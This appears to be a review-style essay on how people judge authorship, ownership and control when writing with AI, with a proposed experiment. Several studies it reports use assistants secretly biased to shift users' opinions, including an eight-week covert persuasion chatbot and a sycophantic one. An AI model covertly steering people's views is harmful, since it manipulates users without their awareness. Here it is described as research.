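The best-known study of this question, *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023), dates from the time of GPT-3, a much weaker language model than today's. Thirty people each produced four postcards about an imaginary trip to New York. They wrote one themselves, changed up to 30 words of an AI draft for another, chose the third from three AI drafts, and used the last exactly as the AI had written it. They then posted each postcard on a blog-style website with an empty field for the author's name.

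Participants also marked a point on a line between "me" and "AI" to show who each text should belong to. They placed all three kinds of AI postcard much closer to "AI" than the one they had written themselves. But for each kind, only six or seven of the 30 participants mentioned the AI in the author field, and most gave just their own name. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect.

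The participants had clicked a button and seen the text appear, so they presumably did not believe they had written it. Their reasons for not crediting the AI were mostly about custom. Some called it a tool, and one pointed out that human ghostwriters had long done the same work without credit.

A second experiment, with 96 people, supports this reading. Everyone received two finished postcards, supposedly one by an AI and one by a human ghostwriter called Sasha. This time they chose the author from a menu that included the AI, Sasha and their own name, and 71 of the 96 credited the AI. The menu could easily have reminded people that they could credit an AI, but it is unlikely to have changed their minds about who wrote the postcard. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so the menu may not explain the whole increase.

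Seventy-nine people credited the human ghostwriter, and 71 credited the AI. Draxler and colleagues report this as a large difference, with a test statistic of 31.92, but the test they describe could not produce a value above 8 from those counts. People apparently treated the two ghostwriters much alike, as one would expect if they were applying an existing custom.

The ownership ratings are based only on self-report, and the question was who a text *should* belong to. That question invites an opinion about fairness, and someone could feel attached to a postcard but think the AI deserved it. The names in the author field, by contrast, record what people did.

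In the first experiment, participants felt more in control when they could edit a draft than when they could only choose or accept one, but their ownership ratings did not reliably differ among the three conditions. With 30 participants, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest difference.

### Forgetting whose idea it was

Signing a text is weak evidence that the signer believes they wrote it. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked people directly what they believed and checked their answers against a record.

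In one experiment, 184 people proposed solutions to eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans. For each problem, they noted five ideas in a few keywords, and later wrote a sentence explaining each idea. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, they saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI support, and then did the same for the wording.

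The table shows the results for ideas. The third column follows from the published accuracy figures.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Said the idea came with AI support | Right about the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 7.6% | 92.4% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 37.7% |
| Participant | AI | 36.0% | 64.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 79.3% |

When people had written up an AI's idea in their own words, they usually remembered the idea as theirs. They were right less often than if they had guessed, so forgetting alone can't explain the result. They must have relied on a misleading cue, and the table suggests that it was who had written the sentence. People credited the AI with an idea about as often when it had supplied only the sentence (36.0%) as when it had supplied only the idea (37.7%).

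The third row shows the opposite error. In more than a third of these cases, people credited the AI with an idea they had thought of themselves. Facilitators credited their partner with their own words because they believed the partner could write. Here, people seem to have inferred from the polished wording that the idea was the AI's.

These are memory errors. Participants must have known where an AI idea came from when they entered it, because the software let them do so only by copying it from the chatbot. Conventions about credit don't explain the answers, since the researchers asked where each idea had come from, not who should get credit for it.

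Some of the errors may be smaller than they look. One participant took the words "Resilient Infrastructure" from the chatbot and turned them into an explanation of how tough buildings, roads and utilities withstand floods and storms. If she later said that the underlying idea was her own, she would be overlooking the AI's part, but she had done much of the thinking. Participants could answer only "on my own" or "with AI support", so they could not divide the credit.

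Zindulka and colleagues also used a statistical model to separate remembering from guessing. They estimate that people who recognised an item remembered the source of the idea 39% of the time and the source of the sentence 62% of the time. When people guessed, they tended to credit themselves with ideas and the AI with sentences. The ideas in most people's heads have nearly always been their own, but people may have learned to associate fluent prose with chatbots.

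Memory was also poor in general, since people claimed to have worked on about a quarter of the sentences they had never seen. Yet their confidence about AI ideas they had written up themselves averaged 80 out of 100, and it gave no useful indication of whether they were right.

People were much better at remembering who had written the sentences, getting 79% to 92% right. They had the sentences in front of them, and more than half said they had looked for clues in the style. An honest writer who has to declare AI use weeks later could therefore be fairly accurate about the wording but quite wrong about the ideas.

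### What makes a text feel like one's own

People's feeling that a text is theirs, called psychological ownership, need not match what they remember or what they contributed. In Zhang, Bu and Dhillon's *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), 176 people wrote an email without help, a proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", an AI in the role of a writing coach. The AI suggested one sentence at a time, only when asked, and writers could accept or ignore each suggestion.

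Every participant wrote an email unaided, and a proposal and a cover letter with AI help. On a seven-point scale, their sense of ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. Some loss of ownership seems appropriate, since the software's logs show that about 30% of the words in the assisted texts came from the AI. But people may also feel more attached to one kind of document than another, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the task.

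The comparison between groups is more informative. For a random half of the participants, the AI imitated the style of a writing sample they had supplied. These participants reported 0.43 points more ownership than the others, even though the AI wrote about five percentage points more of their text.

The ownership score averages answers about personal ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection. A sentence in your own style may well feel more personal whoever wrote it, so a higher score isn't a false claim of authorship. But because the score can rise for this reason, nobody should use it to estimate how much a person contributed.

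Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to a better match with the writer's voice. However, participants in the personalised group had also provided a sample of their writing, and that alone might have made them feel more invested. In the postcard experiment, all 30 people provided writing samples, but the AI imitated the style of only half the participants. Sense of ownership did not reliably differ between the two groups, although both were very small.

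*Vibe Interventions* (Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues, 2026) tested personalisation separately from the ability to request changes. Each of the 300 participants received a small app to help them walk more, eat better or spend less time on screens. An AI made the apps for four of the five groups. In one of these four groups, the AI used information about each participant's interests; in another, participants could request revisions; a third group had both, and the fourth had neither.

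People reported more ownership of an app that drew on their interests than of one that did not. Being able to revise the app had no detectable effect on ownership. People who revised more often reported less ownership, though this may only be because dissatisfied people ask for more changes. The ratings are self-reported, and findings about an app may not apply to text. Still, giving people more say over a product evidently doesn't guarantee that they will feel it is theirs.

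People also disagree about which contribution makes a text theirs. In *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025) interviewed nine professional creative writers and nine non-professionals after each had spent 15 minutes writing with an AI. The non-professionals tended to feel that a story was theirs if they had supplied the ideas. The professionals cared more about style and wording, and one novelist no longer felt like the author once the AI added sentences to the text.

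Other writers judged ownership by effort. A playwright said that packaged pancake batter in the 1950s needed only water, but cooks felt they were cheating until the makers told them to add an egg. The paper's title comes from this story. Another writer said he could call a piece his own only if he had "sweated it out".

Two people could therefore contribute equally to the same story and give opposite answers about ownership, without either being wrong about what happened. The answers come only from interviews with 18 people, so they can show which views exist but not how common those views are.

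### Feeling in control without feeling like the author

In Wang and Pushkarna's *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026), eight people rated several of these experiences side by side. They used a system that turns a short request into a picture, story or video, but first shows the user its assumptions. For example, someone who asks for a picture of a cat hosting a party can see that the system has added a patio and change that before it generates anything.

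Participants rated each experience from 1 (diminished) to 5 (augmented), where 3 meant that the system had preserved it.

| Experience | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Sense of agency | 4.09 |
| Control | 3.89 |
| Ownership | 3.22 |
| Authorship, meaning willingness to claim public credit | 2.75 |

The difference between the agency and authorship ratings is striking but easy to misread, because the ratings measure how much each feeling changed, not how strong it was. A rating of 2.75 therefore doesn't mean that people felt little authorship. One participant said that authorship "doesn't change because I am still the author regardless", and someone with that view could choose 3, meaning no change, while feeling like the sole author. Only seven people rated authorship, and their ratings varied so much that the difference between 2.75 and 3 could easily be due to chance. All the data are self-reports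 from people who worked at the same institution as the researchers.

Participants' comments show more clearly than the averages how people can control a result without feeling that it is theirs. One participant felt no ownership of the final product because the system had offered options at every step, and by the end they were no longer sure it was what they had originally wanted. Another thought they might have felt more ownership if they had started with their own idea instead of exploring. Both had influenced the outcome, but they could reasonably feel that the idea had come from elsewhere.

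The clearest candidate for a false claim of control comes from Carrera and colleagues' interviews. Six of the 18 participants used a version with menus for tone and style and sliders for "creativity" and "verbosity", none of which had any effect. One participant still said, "I can make it better by controlling that parameter". Another turned the sliders down halfway through and noticed that they made little difference.

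Even here the evidence is thin, because some of the confident remarks were about what users in general would feel, and the researchers did not ask people to estimate how much the sliders had changed the text. The participants also had real control over other things, since they decided when to ask for text and could delete whatever they disliked.

People can also have real control and use it carelessly. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people write a cover letter with an AI. It offered five suggestions at a time, two of which contained a deliberate spelling or grammar mistake. Before writing, half the participants watched a video on how to use the system, and the other half watched a longer one that also explained how it worked.

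The researchers expected the explanation to make people more careful, but the group that received it accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters, and their finished letters contained more errors. Both groups still reported similarly high control and ownership. They were not wrong to feel in control, since they could reject any suggestion, but their ratings did not reflect the difference in how many mistakes they let through.

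The finding about faulty suggestions comes from an exploratory analysis, and the group that saw the explanation had fewer native English speakers (42% versus 67%). Rismani and colleagues found no sign that this imbalance caused the difference, but with 24 people in each group, they could have missed an effect. They measured errors with logs and a grammar checker, while participants reported their own feelings of control and ownership.

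Seven participants estimated their own contribution at roughly 75% to 85%. One of them explained that the letter described her experiences, although the AI "helped me formulate most of the words". She based her estimate on the letter's content, and a count of the words she wrote might give a lower figure.

### Mistaking help for knowledge

People may also overestimate what they know after getting help, without claiming any particular sentence or idea as their own. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) asked some people to look up explanations online, such as how a zipper works, and told others not to use the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics. Those who had searched rated themselves higher, even when their searches had found no answers. The searches had not covered the topics they rated, so Fisher and colleagues concluded that people mistake access to information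 for their own knowledge.

In 2023, Eliseev and Marsh replicated the finding that people who search for explanations rate their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. But people who only saw a list of search results before reading were just as confident as those who had searched. The preview may make the material feel familiar, and people may mistake that familiarity for understanding. If so, they are wrong about how much they know, which need not involve any belief about who did the work.

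Both results rest on self-ratings. As a check, Ward (2021) asked people who had answered general-knowledge questions with Google how well they would do on a later test without it. Their predictions were too high, so they had overestimated what they could do on their own.

The evidence with AI is less direct. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) gave 246 people ChatGPT and 20 logic problems from the admission test for American law schools. The participants scored about 3 points higher than a comparison population who had worked without AI, but they overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Those scores were achieved together with ChatGPT, so someone who trusted ChatGPT too much would make the same error even if they gave it all the credit.

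At the end of the memory test, Zindulka and colleagues also asked participants how often they had identified the source correctly. Participants overestimated their accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. This overconfidence about memory does not show that using the chatbot made them think they were better at having ideas. Researchers could test that by adapting Ward's method, asking people who had worked with an AI how well they would do without it and then taking it away.

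## How could one tell whether an AI user who feels in control is in control?

To find out whether people control what an assistant produces while using it, researchers have to change either what the user wants or what the assistant does. Taking the assistant away shows only how well people work without it.

### Changing the intention

Measuring actual control directly would require rerunning the same moment with a different intention, which nobody can do. Experimenters can instead assign intentions at random and compare the results. Suppose they ask some people to write a letter in favour of a new bypass and others to write one against it. They also secretly set the assistant to favour one side or the other, and independent readers score each letter from 0 (firmly against) to 100 (firmly for). The scores here are invented.

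| What the writer intends | Assistant leans for | Assistant leans against |
|---|---|---|
| A letter for the bypass | 85 | 65 |
| A letter against the bypass | 45 | 25 |

Changing the writer's intention moves the letter by 40 points, whichever way the assistant leans, while changing the assistant moves it by 20. These writers have a good deal of control over which side the letter takes, but they might have hardly any over which arguments it uses, so experimenters would have to test each feature separately.

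One test of control is whether the letter changes when the user's intention changes. She can get the letter she wanted without having controlled what it said. An assistant with access to her old emails might correctly predict that she favours the bypass and write a letter for it without using anything she typed that day. She would be satisfied, and would discover the problem only if she had changed her mind that morning, because the letter would still favour the bypass. The red light in the *Myo Action* study provided this kind of test by changing what people meant to do.

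People can even feel more in control when a machine ignores some of their commands. In an experiment reported in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015), participants used two keys to steer a dot into a square. When the computer ignored their wrong key presses, they did better and felt more agency, although the dot responded to fewer of their commands. *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency* adds that this happened only when the dot was slow to respond.

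People judge their control better when they can see what happens if they don't act. Penton and colleagues describe an experiment by Shanks and Dickinson in which pressing a button produced an outcome 85% of the time in every group. The groups differed only in how often the outcome occurred without a press, and people's ratings of control varied with that frequency. Someone who likes a letter an AI assistant wrote for her rarely sees what the assistant would have written if she had asked for the opposite.

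Researchers can also measure an AI's influence by comparing how people respond when it gives different answers. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer. They changed their own answer on about 33% of trials when the AI disagreed and on 0.3% when it agreed. The 0.3% figure suggests that they would seldom have changed their answers anyway, although the AI may have disagreed more often about faces that were hard to judge.

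### Sensitivity and bias

Once experimenters know who determined each result, they can check whether users know it too. In another invented example, people try two interfaces, A and B, and determine half of the results with each. After every result, they say whether it was "mine".

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Said "mine" when the user determined the result | 90% | 70% |
| Said "mine" when the machine determined it | 60% | 30% |
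| Said "mine" overall | 75% | 50% |
| Answered correctly overall | 65% | 70% |

Interface A feels far more controllable, but users had the same amount of control over both. They were also about equally good at recognising it. Signal detection theory shows this by separating sensitivity (d′), which is how well people tell two situations apart, from the criterion (c), which is how readily they give one of the answers:

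d′ = z(correct claims) − z(false claims)

c = −½ × (z(correct claims) + z(false claims))

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.282.

- Interface A: d′ = 1.282 − 0.253 = 1.03, and c = −½ × (1.282 + 0.253) = −0.77
- Interface B: d′ = 0.524 − (−0.524) = 1.05, and c = −½ × (0.524 − 0.524) = 0

Sensitivity is about 1 for both interfaces. The negative criterion for A means its users are more inclined to say "mine" regardless of who determined the result. A designer who looked only at the overall figures, 75% and 50%, would wrongly conclude that A gives people more control.

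The criterion can shift while sensitivity stays the same. In *Audiomotor Temporal Recalibration Modulates Decision Criterion of Self-Agency but Not Perceptual Sensitivity*, Sugano (2021) had people tap out a rhythm and hear each tone either 80 or 180 milliseconds after the tap, then judge whether they or a computer controlled the tones. Getting used to the longer delay changed how readily people said they controlled the tones, but not how well they could tell their own tones from the computer's.

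Yon, Bunce and Press (2020), in *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, applied the same analysis to hand movements. Their 48 participants traced circles with a hidden hand while watching a dot that either followed the hand or replayed a movement from an earlier trial. Participants said they had controlled the dot on 88% of the trials where they had and 36% of the trials where they had not. The formula gives a d′ of about 1.5 for these averages, while Yon and colleagues calculated d′ for each participant and report a mean of 1.24. Participants were also biased towards claiming control.

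Participants falsely claimed control more often when the replayed movement happened to resemble their own. Yon and colleagues argue that this can explain the bias without assuming that people have an inflated idea of their powers. Their simulation of people who relied only on the resemblance also leaned towards claiming control, but less strongly than the real participants did (c = −0.22, compared with −0.71). A second model predicted individual differences in bias well, and adding a general readiness to claim control did not improve its predictions.

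An AI assistant's output can resemble its user's work more reliably than a replayed dot, because its makers design it to predict what she wants. The better it predicts, the harder it becomes to tell its contribution from hers. She could therefore make more false claims of authorship even if she weighed the evidence sensibly.

### Which dot is mine?

Control-discrimination tasks, which Wen and Haggard have used in several studies, largely avoid this kind of bias by asking people *which* of two things they control. A tendency to claim control over everything does not help them, because only one answer is right.

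In a version reported in *Metacognition bridges experiences and beliefs in sense of agency* (Veillette, Ho and Nusbaum, 2024), two dots moved around the screen, and the participant's mouse partly steered one of them. After four seconds, participants chose the dot they thought they had influenced. The computer adjusted the difficulty to find how much control each person needed to choose correctly 75% of the time. On average, they needed only about 2% control over the dot's path.

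In *Prediction error and regularity detection underlie two dissociable mechanisms*, Wen and Haggard (2019) distinguish two ways people may tell whether they control something: comparing feedback with a prediction, as in the comparator model, and detecting regularities between actions and events. A person might not be able to predict where a dot will go but still notice that it tends to turn when she turns the mouse. Someone writing with an AI has much less evidence, since she may make only a few requests in an hour, each about something different.

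Veillette and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in each choice. From these ratings they calculated meta-d′, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the sensitivity that would produce confidence ratings this informative if people had full access to the evidence behind their choices. An AI user who is unsure when she is wrong at least knows what to check. Zindulka and colleagues' participants had no such warning when they claimed the AI's ideas as their own.

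Neither ability was closely related to people's general beliefs about their agency. People who needed more control to find their dot were slightly more likely to report lacking control in general (a correlation of .19), and people whose confidence was more informative were slightly less likely to (−.24). A questionnaire about agency therefore cannot replace the task.

### Opinions that shift without people noticing

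Several experiments have randomly varied which side of an issue an AI took and then surveyed the participants. An early example is *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), in which 1,506 people wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a GPT-3 assistant whose suggestions argued that it is, some had one that argued the opposite, and a control group wrote unaided. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group.

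To measure awareness, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants whether the assistant's suggestions were balanced and reasonable, and whether the assistant had "inspired or changed" their thinking and argument. Only 10% of participants whose view the assistant supported said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose view it opposed. About 34% of the first group and 20% of the second said the assistant had affected their argument.

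The researchers conclude that people were often unaware of the influence. That is likely, but the group averages do not show that any particular person's denial was wrong. A rise from 35% to 45% could occur if only one person in ten changed their answer. Most people could then truthfully say that the assistant had not changed their opinion. The assistant had a larger effect on the posts, so people were probably wrong more often when they denied that it had influenced their argument.

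*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. Biased AI suggestions moved writers' opinions nearly half a point on a five-point scale, compared with the opinions of people who wrote unaided. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions. A list of the AI's arguments had less effect than suggestions that appeared as people typed.

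The second experiment had 1,097 participants and covered topics such as the death penalty and fracking. The researchers measured opinions weeks beforehand and again found a shift towards the AI's side. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced. Dolan reports that most people denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

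In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues also warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others about it afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result for a chatbot that defended whatever the user had done in a personal dispute.

A warning might fail because people don't notice the influence as it happens. Or they might notice the arguments, find them convincing and change their minds, so the essay still says what they now mean. They would then have kept control of the writing, but the AI would have influenced the earlier step Kong describes, forming a decision. The weaker effect of the plain list suggests the arguments alone do not explain the shift. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible reason people miss the influence. Writers rework suggestions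 in their own tone and add their own experiences, which leaves the AI's framing inside what reads as their own reasoning. The study was not designed to establish cause and effect.

All of these writers had to write about the topic on which the AI was biased. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested more ordinary use with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, some of them used a chatbot that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no version of the question, which by itself could easily be chance. A single openly persuasive conversation moved opinion by 21 points. The covert effect was small partly because 40% of the people with the covertly persuasive chatbot never saw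 it mention the topic.

Velez and colleagues measured awareness by asking people about the chatbot. On five-point scales, people who used the covert version rated it 0.13 points higher for trying to persuade them and 0.12 points higher for bias than a control group did. But people can notice that a chatbot is pushing a view without knowing whether it has changed theirs. They can also be persuaded despite noticing, since the open conversation was much more obvious to participants than the covert arguments and still persuaded them far more.

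### The missing experiment

These studies varied the AI but not what users set out to say, so they measured the AI's influence rather than users' control. They also tested each person on only one topic, which is too little to show how well anyone can tell when they are in control. An experiment in which each person writes many short pieces could measure both users' control and how well they can tell when they have it.

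A week before the session, about 200 people would say whether they were for or against each of 160 everyday proposals, such as allowing dogs in an office. In the session, they would see each proposal again and argue for their own view or, on a random quarter of trials, for the opposite one. They would type a note of a few words, and an assistant would write a sentence, using the note on a random half of trials. On the rest, it would not receive the note and would argue for the view the person had given a week earlier. The same model would write both kinds of sentence, with the same delay.

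When people argue for their own view, both kinds of sentence should end up on the side they want. The trials with the opposite view reveal the difference:

control = share of sentences that argue the person's original view when they mean to argue it − share that argue it when they mean to argue the opposite

This measure should be close to 1 when the assistant uses the note and close to 0 when it does not. The measure covers only control over which side a sentence takes, but readers could score the choice of arguments the same way.

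After each sentence, participants would say whether the assistant had used their note and how confident they were. They would also rate how much control they felt and, separately, how much the sentence felt like their own, because ownership ratings can rise without any change in control. In another block, they would write sentences unaided and rate them on the same scales, to show how people rate work they fully control.

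The most informative trials are those on which the sentence argues the side the person wanted. Suppose people say "it used my note" on 85% of these trials when the assistant used the note and on 80% when it did not. Their sensitivity (d′) is only 0.2, so they can hardly tell whether the assistant used their note. If the second figure were 20%, d′ would be 1.9. Now suppose the experimenters tell another group that the assistant ignores most notes, and the figures fall from 85% and 80% to 60% and 53%. Sensitivity is still about 0.2, so the warning has made people more sceptical but no better at recognising their own influence.

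To compare the theories, the experimenters would also make the letters appear 200 milliseconds late while people typed some of their notes. The theories predict different effects of this delay on felt control.

| Theory | Sentence takes the intended side | Letters appear late | People hear that the assistant ignores most notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator model | Little effect, since the typing felt as predicted either way | Lowers it | Little effect |
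| Apparent mental causation | Raises it, whether or not the assistant used the note | Little effect | Lowers it, because the assistant is a rival cause |
| Cue integration | Raises it | Lowers it | Lowers it, most of all when the note was vague |

Cue integration predicts the last result because nearly any sentence on the right side fits a vague note, so a match is weak evidence and people should rely more on what they have heard about the assistant. Unlike apparent mental causation, the comparator model predicts an effect of the late letters. It would still predict that effect if a defender added that people also predict the content of the sentence, which could explain why a match matters.

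Asking about control 160 times would make people unusually watchful. A separate group should therefore each write one long document and answer questions only at the end. For a random half of them, the assistant would stop using their notes halfway through. *Categorical Perception of Control* describes a much faster version of this test, in which people had to say whether their control over a dot had changed. Sometimes it changed by 20 percentage points after three seconds. In the document test, each person would give only one answer, so the experimenters could calculate sensitivity for the group but not for any individual.
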